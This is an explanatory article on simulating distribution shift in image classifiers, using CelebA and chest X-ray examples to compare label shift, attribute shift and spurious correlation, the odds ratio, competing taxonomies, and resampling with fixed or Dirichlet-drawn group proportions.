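# Simulated distribution shift in image classification: label shift, attribute shift and spurious correlation

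## Labels, attributes and groups in an image dataset

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one of a fixed list of answers, such as "blond" or "not blond". Developers train a neural network to do this by giving it many pictures with the right answers, then measure it on test pictures kept out of training. The test score is a fair forecast of later performance if the later pictures are of the same kinds, in the same proportions. Often they differ because the people in them, the hospital or the camera has changed. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift. In a simulated shift, they create the difference on purpose, usually by taking a dataset with detailed annotations and choosing how many pictures of each kind go into the training and test sets.

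### Standard training

Write x for an image and y for its label, the property that the classifier must predict. For each image the network f puts out a probability for every possible label, and a loss function L turns that output into a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right label, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Standard training adjusts the network to make the average penalty over all n training images as small as possible:

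average training loss = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe the goal as minimising the risk, which is the expected loss on images from a distribution p, where p gives the probability of each combination of image and label. The risk can't be computed from a finite set of images, so ERM minimises the average loss over those images instead.

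Every training image counts the same in this average, so a kind of picture that makes up 1% of the training set has little effect on it. The formula also contains only images and labels, so nothing in it marks the background of a picture as irrelevant. If most pictures with one label share a background, using that background lowers the loss. This can do great harm, but only when new pictures come from a different distribution than the training set.

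In a well-known example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia was far more common in images from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%). They trained one network on images from both sites and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sites and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

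Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives 0.861 on the pooled test images. Within each hospital, where that ranking is no help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, and one of its strongest cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

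Later accounts tend to simplify this. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) states that the pneumonia network bases its predictions on hospital-specific markers. The original evidence is less direct, since the maps that highlighted the tokens came from the network trained to identify the hospital, and most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

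An experiment by Zech and colleagues provides better evidence. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from a second hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals differed. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the second hospital, the score on the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap, so the fall there is less certain than the increased gap between the Indiana score and the score on the two hospitals. This was already a simulated shift, because the researchers chose how many images had each combination of disease and hospital.

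### CelebA

Most work of this kind uses photographs of faces instead, because one public dataset, CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes), has unusually rich annotations. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced it. According to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the web page of MMLAB, the Hong Kong laboratory that distributes it, CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, all taken from the internet and available only for non-commercial research.

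Each photograph has forty yes/no attributes. Some describe the face or hair (Blond_Hair, Bald, Pointy_Nose), some describe what the person is wearing or doing (Eyeglasses, Smiling), and a few, such as Attractive, are matters of opinion. A professional labelling company supplied the values; *Fairness GAN* (2018) describes the annotators as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) documents errors in some of the values.

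Liu and colleagues divided the photographs by person, so that no celebrity appeared in both the training and test sets. The official split follows the same pattern. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists 162,770 training images, 19,867 validation images (for choosing settings such as the length of training) and 19,962 test images.

CelebA itself does not single out any of the forty properties as the one to predict. Liu and colleagues predicted all of them, with accuracies from 66% for an oval face to 99% for eyeglasses and hats. A researcher who wants to simulate a shift picks one property as the label y and another as the attribute a, an annotated property that the classifier is not asked to predict. Forty properties allow 40 × 39 = 1,560 such ordered pairs, and the literature has used a fair variety:

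- *Fairness GAN* takes Attractive as the label and Male as the attribute.
- *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) takes Smiling as the label and, in some of its settings, varies how closely Mouth_Slightly_Open goes with it.
- *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes gender the label and varies eight other attributes.

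*OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) uses many pairs of label and attribute to create a large collection of datasets with different shifts. The experimenter therefore decides which property is the label and which is the attribute, and gender has served as both in different studies.

### The label-attribute table

The usual CelebA task comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The label is blond hair and the attribute is gender, recorded as the annotators' yes or no under the heading Male. A group is all the images with the same label value and the same attribute value, so this task has four groups. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists the number of training images in each group, and the shares and totals are calculated from those counts.

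| Training images | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 (44.0%) | 66,874 (41.1%) | 138,503 (85.1%) |
| Blond | 22,880 (14.1%) | 1,387 (0.9%) | 24,267 (14.9%) |
| Total | 94,509 (58.1%) | 68,261 (41.9%) | 162,770 |

The four inner percentages form the label-attribute table, written p(y,a). The margins show how common each label and each attribute value is. The columns show that label and attribute are associated, since about 24% of the women are blond and about 2% of the men. A rule that labels every man "not blond", regardless of his hair color, is right for 98% of the men in the training set. Label shift, attribute shift and spurious correlation all concern changes in this table.

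In the official test split, only 180 of the 19,962 images show blond men, also 0.9%, so a classifier that relies on gender loses very little accuracy there. Delzer and Bender point out more generally that validation and test data often contain the same misleading association as the training data, in which case average accuracy overstates how well a classifier will do elsewhere.

The arithmetic behind this is short. To find overall accuracy, count the correct answers group by group, add them up and divide by the number of images. That amounts to averaging the group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share:

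overall accuracy = Σ p(y,a) · accuracy(y,a), summed over all groups

Take a hypothetical classifier that is right for 95% of non-blond women, 99% of non-blond men, 85% of blond women and 45% of blond men. With shares rounded to 44, 41, 14 and 1%, its overall accuracy is

0.44 × 95 + 0.41 × 99 + 0.14 × 85 + 0.01 × 45 = 94.7%

On a test set in which the four groups are equally large, the same classifier scores (95 + 99 + 85 + 45) / 4 = 81%. Its accuracy within each group is unchanged. The overall score is lower because the group shares have changed, with blond men rising from 1% to 25% of the images. At the original shares, classifying every blond man correctly would have raised the overall score by only about half a percentage point.

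These invented figures are close to measured ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on CelebA and found 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst of the four groups. Seven years later, Luo and colleagues repeated standard training as a baseline and reported 95.5% on average and 44.6% on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues made their second image dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. They gave the test set a different mix of groups from the training set. To report an average that matched the training mix, they measured results for each group separately and weighted them by the group's share of the training set.

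### What stays fixed when the table changes

Moving from one set of weights to another in this way rests on an assumption, and nearly all simulations of this type share it. The probability of meeting a particular image together with its label and attribute splits into two factors:

p(x,y,a) = p(y,a) · p(x|y,a)

The first factor, p(y,a), is the table. The second, p(x|y,a), is the probability of x given y and a, and it describes the images inside a group. For blond men, it covers everything their photographs show, such as ages, poses, lighting and hats, and how often each appears. The assumption is that p(x|y,a) is the same in training and at test, and that only p(y,a) changes.

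Wiles and colleagues state it for any number of attributes at once. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea as a mixture in which each group has its own fixed distribution of images and a shift changes only the groups' weights. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also requires each label to stay as common as before, to isolate changes in the association between label and attribute.

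If the distribution of images within each group stays the same, a trained classifier keeps its four group accuracies whatever the test table looks like, apart from sampling noise. Its overall accuracy on any table is then a weighted average of those four accuracies, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest. For the hypothetical classifier above, every mixture of the four groups gives an accuracy between 45% and 99%. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact, stated for losses. Because the worst possible mixture puts all its weight on a single group, they can compare a handful of groups instead of searching over infinitely many test mixtures.

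None of this applies when the training table changes. A network trained on a different mix of images is a different classifier, so its group accuracies have to be measured again. In the X-ray experiment, the five training sets produced five networks, and the scores of one could not have been calculated from those of another.

Experimenters can make the assumption hold by sampling at random within each group. Randomly discarding half of the images of blond women changes the counts in the table, but the remaining images are still typical of the group. Outside experiments, nobody samples at random, and the assumption can fail even when the counts stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) creates this kind of failure in CelebA by using only blond men without glasses in the training set and only blond men with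 glasses in the test set. Accuracy on blond men without glasses is then a poor predictor of accuracy on the blond men in the test set.

At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with light and dark reversed. If the hospital began to X-ray more of its emergency patients while the overall rate of pneumonia stayed the same, the proportions in a table of disease by hospital would not change, but the images in the group "Mount Sinai, pneumonia" would look different.

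Adding the department to the table as a second attribute would make that change visible, but the number of groups grows quickly. In a supplementary experiment, Sagawa and colleagues combined blond hair with five yes/no attributes, which gave 2⁶ = 64 groups. Combining all forty CelebA properties would give 2⁴⁰ groups, about a trillion, for some 200,000 photographs. In every study, researchers therefore leave most properties out of the table and have to assume that the mix of those properties stays the same within each group.

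## Label shift, attribute shift and spurious correlation compared

A label-attribute table with two labels and two attribute values has four cells that add up to 100%, so three numbers determine it. Label shift, attribute shift and correlation shift change these percentages in different ways, but the kind of images in each cell stays the same.

Suppose the label is smiling, the attribute is an open mouth, and 45% of the faces in the training set smile with an open mouth, 5% smile with a closed mouth, 5% have an open mouth but no smile, and 45% have neither. We write p for these proportions in the training set and q for the corresponding proportions in the test set.

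A label shift multiplies all cells with the same label by the same factor, q(y,a) = w(y) · p(y,a). For example, raising the share of smiling faces from 50% to 80% multiplies the smiling cells by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the non-smiling cells by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An attribute shift multiplies all cells with the same attribute value by the same factor, q(y,a) = v(a) · p(y,a). Both shifts rescale the table in the same way and differ only in that the classifier has to predict the label, not the attribute.

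A pure correlation shift does not change the label or attribute totals. In a two-by-two table, the only way to do this is to take the same share from two diagonally opposite cells and add it to the other two. Moving 20 percentage points makes the four groups equal, and moving 40 reverses the association, so that most smiling faces have closed mouths. The original association is called a "spurious correlation" if it need not hold at test time. The training table alone can't show whether an association is spurious.

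| | Training | Label shift | Attribute shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, open mouth | 45% | 72% | 72% | 25% |
| Smiling, closed mouth | 5% | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Not smiling, open mouth | 5% | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| Not smiling, closed mouth | 45% | 18% | 18% | 25% |
| All smiling faces | 50% | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| All open mouths | 50% | 74% | 80% | 50% |
| Open mouths among smiling faces | 90% | 90% | 97% | 50% |
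| Smiling faces among open mouths | 90% | 97% | 90% | 50% |
| Odds ratio | 81 | 81 | 81 | 1 |

The label shift also raised the share of open mouths from 50% to 74%. Mouths are open in 90% of the smiling faces and 10% of the others, so a set with 80% smiling faces has 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% open mouths. A label shift leaves an attribute's overall share unchanged only if the attribute is equally common under both labels. In CelebA, for example, women make up 94% of the blond training images and 52% of the rest. Reweighting the training set so that half the images show blond people raises the share of women from 58% to 73%.

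### The odds ratio

The last row of the table separates correlation shift from the other two. Among open mouths, the odds of a smile are 45 to 5, or 9. Among closed mouths they are 5 to 45, or 1/9. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, here 81. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the label first:

odds ratio = p(1,1) · p(0,0) / [p(1,0) · p(0,1)]

A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means that the association runs the other way.

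Combining a label shift with an attribute shift multiplies every cell by a label factor and an attribute factor, w(y) · v(a). The numerator of the odds ratio is then multiplied by w(1)v(1) · w(0)v(0) and the denominator by w(1)v(0) · w(0)v(1), which are equal and cancel. The odds ratio therefore does not change under any label shift or attribute shift, alone or together.

For correlation shift, call the label total r, the attribute total c and the cell p(1,1) t. The other three cells follow by subtraction:

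odds ratio = t · (1 − r − c + t) / [(r − t) · (c − t)]

If r and c stay fixed and t rises, both factors in the numerator grow and both in the denominator shrink, so the odds ratio rises. Changing the association while holding the totals fixed therefore always changes the odds ratio.

Lin (2026), in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, traces this cancellation to the statistician Udny Yule, who in 1912 rescaled the rows and columns of tables to compare their associations on equal terms. Lin also proves the converse, that if two tables have no empty cells and the same odds ratio, one can be turned into the other by multiplying its rows and columns by some set of factors. The label total, the attribute total and the odds ratio are therefore enough to determine a table, as *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022)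 also notes.

In CelebA, 15% of the images show people with blond hair, 58% show women, and the odds ratio between blond hair and being a woman is 15.4. In a test set with four equal groups, both percentages are 50% and the odds ratio is 1. If only the two percentages changed, blond women and non-blond men would each make up 39.8% of the images, and blond men and non-blond women 10.2% each.

Changing one total while holding the other fixed can also change the mix within each class. In the smiling example, only one table has 80% smiling faces, 50% open mouths and the original odds ratio of 81. Its entries are roughly 49.6% smiling with open mouths, 30.4% smiling with closed mouths, 0.4% not smiling with open mouths and 19.6% not smiling with closed mouths. Only 62% of the smiling faces now have open mouths, down from 90%, so this is a label shift combined with an attribute shift.

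Most other measures of association change under reweighting. Hasenclever and Scholz (2013) show in *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* that any measure that stays constant under reweighting must be a function of the odds ratio. The ordinary correlation coefficient is not a function of the odds ratio, and it falls from 0.80 to 0.73 under the label shift in the example. If a study uses this coefficient to measure a spurious correlation, the measured strength can fall when only the label proportions have changed.

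The argument holds only if all four groups are non-empty. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes training data with only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, which leaves six of the nine combinations of shape and colour empty. Reweighting cannot fill an empty group, so it cannot turn this training set into a test set with blue squares. When an attribute value is missing from the training data, every combination that includes it is empty.

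### What happens to p(x|y) and p(y|x)

The general literature on distribution shift usually doesn't include an attribute a. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) formally states the standard definitions. Under label shift, p(x|y) stays the same, so each label keeps its own distribution of images. Under covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input), p(y|x) stays the same, so each image has the same probability of each label as before.

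To see which of these conditions the three shifts satisfy, split the images of one label by attribute value:

p(x|y) = Σ p(a|y) · p(x|y,a), summed over the attribute values

The assumption about groups fixes the second factor. Reweighting by label also preserves p(a|y), so p(x|y) stays the same and the standard definition holds. A correlation shift changes p(a|y). In the example, the share of smiling faces with open mouths falls from 90% to 50%, so the distribution of smiling faces differs from the one in training. A method that relies on a fixed p(x|y) would then use the wrong distribution for both labels. An attribute shift also changes p(x|y) whenever it changes p(a|y), as it does in the table.

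How p(y|x) changes depends on how much the image reveals about the label. For example, a photograph might clearly show an open mouth but be so blurred elsewhere that it gives no other clue to a smile. The probability that it shows a smile is then the share of smiling faces among faces with open mouths. For the same photograph, that probability is 90% in training, 50% after the correlation shift and 10% if the association reverses.

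Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, express this through the log-odds of the label, log[p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)]. If the image reveals the attribute, then

change in log-odds = log[q(1,a) / p(1,a)] − log[q(0,a) / p(0,a)]

In the example, this is zero for the attribute shift. For the label shift, it is log 4, or about 1.4, for every image. For the correlation shift, it is −2.2 for open mouths and +2.2 for closed ones, so no single correction to the classifier's output is right for both.

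An attribute shift is therefore also a covariate shift if the attribute is visible, but p(y|x) can change if the attribute is hidden. For example, if a photograph is too blurred to reveal either the smile or the mouth, the probability that the person is smiling is 50% in training and 74% after the attribute shift.

An important exception arises when every image fully determines its label, because p(y|x) is then always 0 or 1 and changing the table can't alter it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the label-shift and covariate-shift conditions can then both hold. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats this deterministic labelling as an oversimplification, because it leaves no room for label noise or hidden causes. That seems right for CelebA, which has annotation errors and subjective labels such as Attractive. Correlation shift changes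 p(x|y) whether or not the labelling is deterministic.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, conclude that neither standard condition holds in general when the label-attribute table changes. They instead treat each label-attribute pair as a single label and assume that the distribution of images for each pair, p(x|y,a), stays fixed. Any change in the table is then a label shift over the pairs. Cheng and colleagues make the same assumption under the name "group-label shift".

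*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a change in p(y|x) can come from a changed causal mechanism, a hidden common cause or biased selection, and that all three look the same in the statistics. When an experimenter simulates a shift by choosing which images to include, the cause is selection.

### Four taxonomies translated

Researchers have divided these shifts up in several ways. The table gives a rough translation for four influential or recent schemes.

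| Term used here | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Jiang and Teney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | no separate type | class imbalance | assumed absent | label shift |
| Attribute shift, all values seen | low-data drift | attribute imbalance | no separate type | covariate shift |
| Unseen attribute value | unseen data shift | attribute generalisation | diversity shift | no separate type |
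| Correlation shift | spurious correlation | spurious correlations | correlation shift | spurious correlation |

Wiles and colleagues compare each training set with a test set in which all combinations of attribute values are equally common. They factor the joint distribution of label y and attribute a as p(y,a) = p(y|a) · p(a). Low-data drift makes some attribute values rare in training, and unseen data shift removes them altogether. Both change p(a), whereas spurious correlation changes p(y|a). They argue that these three shifts can be combined to describe any shift in two variables.

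Label shift has no factor of its own when the joint distribution is split into p(y|a) and p(a). For example, if smiling is the label and the four combinations of label and attribute start out equally common, raising the share of smiling faces to 80% changes the group shares to 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. Each attribute value still makes up 50% of the data, but the probability of smiling rises from 50% to 80% for both. Only p(y|a), the factor assigned to spurious correlation, has changed, even though the label and attribute are still independent.

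Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, do include label shift. They divide an image into core features, which carry the label itself, and attributes, and rewrite Bayes' rule as a product of three terms:

p(y|x) = [p(core|y) / p(core)] · [p(a|y,core) / p(a|core)] · p(y)

The first term is treated as stable. Class imbalance distorts the last term, and the other three types of shift concern the middle one. A spurious correlation means that an attribute is much more common with a particular label than overall. Attribute imbalance means that one attribute value is much more common than another among images with the same label.

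The second condition can also hold under spurious correlation. In the training example, open mouths outnumber closed ones by 9 to 1 among smiling faces, which satisfies the condition, but the ratio is 1 to 9 among the other faces. To separate attribute imbalance from spurious correlation, the condition must also require the imbalance to run in the same direction for every label. Real datasets often combine several types. Yang and colleagues list CelebA under spurious correlations and class imbalance, and Waterbirds under those two plus attribute imbalance.

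They measure spurious correlation by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated properties and 1 for perfectly matched ones. Reweighting changes this measure too. In the example, the label shift lowers it from 0.53 to 0.46, although the odds ratio stays at 81.

Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench* (2021), recognise only two types, and define them on features z of the image that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. For a feature with separate values, their measures amount to:

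diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values found in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over shared values z, with the inner sum over labels y

With the open mouth as z, making the four groups equal gives a correlation shift of 0.4, and reversing the association gives 0.8. The diversity shift is zero in both cases.

A pure attribute shift among seen values scores zero on both measures, because it introduces no new value and does not change p(y|a). Ye and colleagues call the three shift types of Wiles and colleagues "very similar" to their own two, but low-data drift has no real counterpart among those two. In practice, a rare enough value would still register as diversity shift, because Ye and colleagues estimate the measures from features that a network extracts and count a feature as unshared if its estimated frequency in either dataset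 is close to zero.

They also assume equal label totals and a fixed rule that assigns each image its label. Under that rule p(y|x) can't change, whereas Jiang and Teney state that a spurious correlation implies a shift in p(y|x). The two accounts are compatible because a complete image may determine the label even when a single feature, such as an open mouth, does not. The share of open-mouthed faces that are smiling can fall from 90% to 50% even if every photograph has an unambiguous label.

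Jiang and Teney describe a training set by three shares: how common one label is, how common one attribute value is, and how often label and attribute agree. For each share, 0.5 means no shift. The third is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect association alone, so its meaning is clear only alongside the other two. In a table of 64, 16, 16 and 4%, smiling and open mouths are each at 80% and are unrelated, yet label and attribute agree in 68% of the images because both "yes" values are common. In the earlier table with 80% smiling faces and 50% open mouths, they agree in 69% of the images but are strongly related, with an odds ratio of 81.

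### The same words with other meanings

"Covariate shift" is the most confusing term. Jiang and Teney introduce it as a change in p(x), but they vary the balance of attribute values. This matches the standard definition only if p(y|x) also stays fixed, which requires that the label proportions within each attribute value stay the same and that the attribute can be determined from the image.

Other authors attach the term to different changes:

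- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, define it as any change in p(x), with no condition on p(y|x). Their examples are faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) applies it to a change in image characteristics, and calls label shift "prevalence shift".
- *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for scientific data, places diversity shift, low-data drift and unseen data shift all under covariate shift.
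- *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) reserves it for features of the surroundings that never occur in training, which would be unseen attribute values here. The accompanying formula, however, holds the distribution of inputs for each label fixed, which is the standard condition for label shift.

The meaning of "label shift" is more settled, but not entirely. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in p(y) with p(x) unchanged. This differs from keeping p(x|y) unchanged, because p(y) can change while p(x) stays the same only if p(y|x) changes for some images. *Face4FairShifts* calls a change in p(y) "semantic shift", and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls it "subpopulation shift". Yang and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for any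 change in the sizes of the groups.

The meanings of "attribute shift" and "correlation shift" also vary. Rudner and colleagues use "attribute shift" for a change in the attribute's distribution within a label, which also covers every pure correlation shift. In *Face4FairShifts*, a correlation shift is any difference in the joint distribution of label and sensitive attribute, so even a pure label shift qualifies. Reconstructing two studies' training and test tables is therefore a safer way to compare them than matching their terms.

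## Simulating a shift by resampling labelled images

To build one of these shifts from an annotated dataset, an experimenter follows five steps:

1. Pick a label and an attribute from the annotations, such as smiling and an open mouth, and sort the images into groups.
2. Choose the label-attribute table that the training set should have.
3. Multiply each share in the table by the planned number of images, and round to whole numbers.
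4. Draw that many images at random from each group, without using any image twice.
5. Build a test set from other images, usually with equal numbers from every group.

The random draws keep p(x|y,a) fixed, apart from chance differences. Jiang and Teney balance the test set so that the imbalance of the training set directly measures the size of the shift.

Training and test images of faces should also show different people, which the official CelebA split guarantees. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* pools all the CelebA images and divides each combination of attributes into training and test images. That division alone doesn't prevent the same celebrity from appearing in both. The label in that study is gender, so a network that recognised a celebrity from training would usually predict the label correctly.

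Papers also differ in the table they use for validation images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* sets aside 15% of the CelebA training images for validation, so the validation set has the same skewed table as the training set. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, balance both the validation and test sets. Jiang and Teney use the same settings in every run without tuning them, arguing that anyone who had validation data from the shifted distribution could train on it. A balanced validation set lets the experimenter pick the settings that work best on the test mix, so scores obtained with one aren't directly comparable with scores obtained without one.

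Resampling the test set instead of the training set is much cheaper, because it doesn't require training a new network.

### From three shares to four counts

Jiang and Teney's three shares can be set to chosen values when building a training set. In the smiling example, d_ls (label shift) is the share of faces that are smiling, d_cs (covariate shift) is the share with open mouths, and d_sc (spurious correlation) is the share with both features or neither.

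To find the counts, add up the three shares. A smiling face with an open mouth counts towards all three. Every other face counts towards exactly one: a smile with a closed mouth towards d_ls, an open mouth without a smile towards d_cs, and a face with neither towards d_sc. If n₁₁ of the n images have both properties, then

n(d_ls + d_cs + d_sc) = 3n₁₁ + (n − n₁₁) = n + 2n₁₁

n₁₁ = n(d_ls + d_cs + d_sc − 1) / 2

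Subtracting n₁₁ from n·d_ls, n·d_cs and n·d_sc gives the other three counts. The last three columns of the table show them for 1,000 images, with the settings in the order (d_ls, d_cs, d_sc).

| Group | Count | (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, open mouth | n(d_ls + d_cs + d_sc − 1)/2 | 450 | 400 | 400 |
| Smiling, closed mouth | n(1 + d_ls − d_cs − d_sc)/2 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
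| Not smiling, open mouth | n(1 − d_ls + d_cs − d_sc)/2 | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| Not smiling, closed mouth | n(1 − d_ls − d_cs + d_sc)/2 | 450 | 100 | 100 |

The setting (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) gives a pure correlation shift compared with a balanced test set, since the numbers of smiling faces and open mouths each stay at 500. The setting (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) gives a label shift, since 800 faces are smiling and half of the images of each label show an open mouth. The last column shows the corresponding attribute shift.

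Some experimenters specify the table differently. In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues train a network on a series of CelebA tasks, each with a different label and with gender as the attribute. Every training set has 4,480 images, half with each label value and half of each gender, and 95% of the images with a given label value show the same gender. This is the setting (0.5, 0.5, 0.95), and it gives two groups of 2,128 images and two of 112.

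Yang and colleagues use a chest X-ray dataset in which 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from another. The agreement share is therefore about 0.9, but the labels are very imbalanced. The smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images, which implies that only about 1.7% of the images show pneumonia.

### Impossible and misleading settings

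Each share can take any value from 0 to 1, but many combinations are impossible. At (0.9, 0.5, 0.9), for example, a set of 1,000 images would need −150 faces with an open mouth and no smile. If 90% of the faces smile and only 50% have open mouths, at least 40% must smile with a closed mouth, so smiles and open mouths can agree in at most 60%. In general, all four counts are zero or more only if

|d_ls + d_cs − 1| ≤ d_sc ≤ 1 − |d_ls − d_cs|

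With 80% smiling faces and 50% open mouths, for example, the agreement share must lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

The possible settings form a tetrahedron inside a cube with one axis for each share. The tetrahedron's four corners are the datasets that contain only one group, and it fills exactly a third of the cube. Picking the three shares independently and uniformly at random would therefore give an impossible setting two times out of three.

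Even a possible setting can be misleading, as an agreement share of 0.5 shows. If label and attribute are independent, they agree in a share of

d_ls · d_cs + (1 − d_ls)(1 − d_cs)

This equals 0.5 whenever either total is 0.5, but if both totals are 0.7, it is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Setting the agreement share to 0.5 then gives counts of 450, 250, 250 and 50 per 1,000 images. Mouths are open in 64% of the smiling faces and 83% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.36. An experimenter who meant only to combine a label shift with an attribute shift would accidentally add a negative correlation.

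Jiang and Teney's single-shift datasets avoid this problem because the other two shares stay at 0.5. In their mixed datasets, an agreement share of 0.5 doesn't generally mean that label and attribute are unrelated. It is safer to choose the two totals and the odds ratio first and then calculate the agreement share from them.

### Drawing the proportions at random

A hand-picked table shows what happens at one setting. To cover many settings, researchers often draw the proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that are never negative and always add up to 100%. In its simplest form, with K labels and one parameter α > 0, the probability density of the shares q₁ to q_K is proportional to

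(q₁ · q₂ · … · q_K)^(α − 1)

A computer can make such a draw by taking K independent random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape parameter α and dividing each by their sum. Every label has an average share of 1/K, and the variance of each share is

(K − 1) / [K²(Kα + 1)]

A smaller α gives more uneven proportions. With ten labels, each label's share averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for α = 10, 9 for α = 1 and 21 for α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, on average about six of the ten labels each receive less than 1% of the images, so a few labels make up almost the whole dataset. With two labels and α = 1, every split from 0:100 to 100:0 is equally likely.

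These draws vary around equal proportions. To centre them on the existing proportions p(y), the experimenter gives each label its own parameter, c · p(y), where a larger c keeps the draws closer to p(y). The variance of each label's proportion is then p(y)(1 − p(y))/(c + 1). In CelebA, where 15% of images are labelled blond, c = 20 gives that share a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

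Once the label proportions are fixed, the experimenter draws images of each label at random and ignores the attributes, which produces a label shift.

Drawing the shares of the four groups from a Dirichlet distribution instead changes the label total, the attribute total and the association together. At α = 1, all possible tables are equally likely. These three quantities are linear functions of the group shares, so all points in the tetrahedron are equally likely too. Jiang and Teney sample the settings of their mixed datasets uniformly from the possible ones, which is equivalent to using α = 1. In about 12% of such draws, at least one group makes up less than 1% of the images.

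Two draws at a small α can differ greatly in difficulty, so a fair comparison of training methods uses the same draws for all of them.

### The rarest group limits the size

If no image appears twice, a group with N(y,a) available images and a target share of q(y,a) allows a dataset of at most N(y,a)/q(y,a) images. The group with the lowest such number sets the limit for the whole dataset:

largest possible n = minimum of N(y,a) / q(y,a) over all groups

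In the CelebA training set, the 1,387 blond men usually limit the size of a resampled dataset. Suppose half the images should show blond people and half should show women. If 90% of the blond people are women, blond men make up 5% of the dataset, which can then have at most 1,387/0.05 = 27,740 images. The limit falls to 5,548 if the four groups are equal in size, and to 3,082 if 90% of the blond people are men.

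Training each network on the largest possible set would mix the effect of the correlation with the effect of having up to nine times as much data. For a fair comparison, all three sets need to be the same size, at most 3,082 images each, which is less than 2% of the original 162,770.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* could not closely match training set sizes across shifts in Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn objects, where its main training sets range from 49 to 624 images. It therefore compares shift types mainly on CelebA and dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, where the sizes match closely. The main CelebA training sets have only 224 to 227 images. Gender and three yes/no attributes (black hair, smiling and straight hair) form 16 combinations, and the study chose these attributes because they offered enough images.

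The CelebA training sets of Jiang and Teney are also small, with 200, 500 or 1,000 images. In most of their image experiments, they start from a network already trained on other images and train only a final layer. Results from such sets may not apply to networks trained on hundreds of thousands of images.

Drawing some images more than once removes the size limit but adds no new faces. Luo and colleagues warn that repeating images can reduce effective diversity and encourage overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't help it classify new ones.

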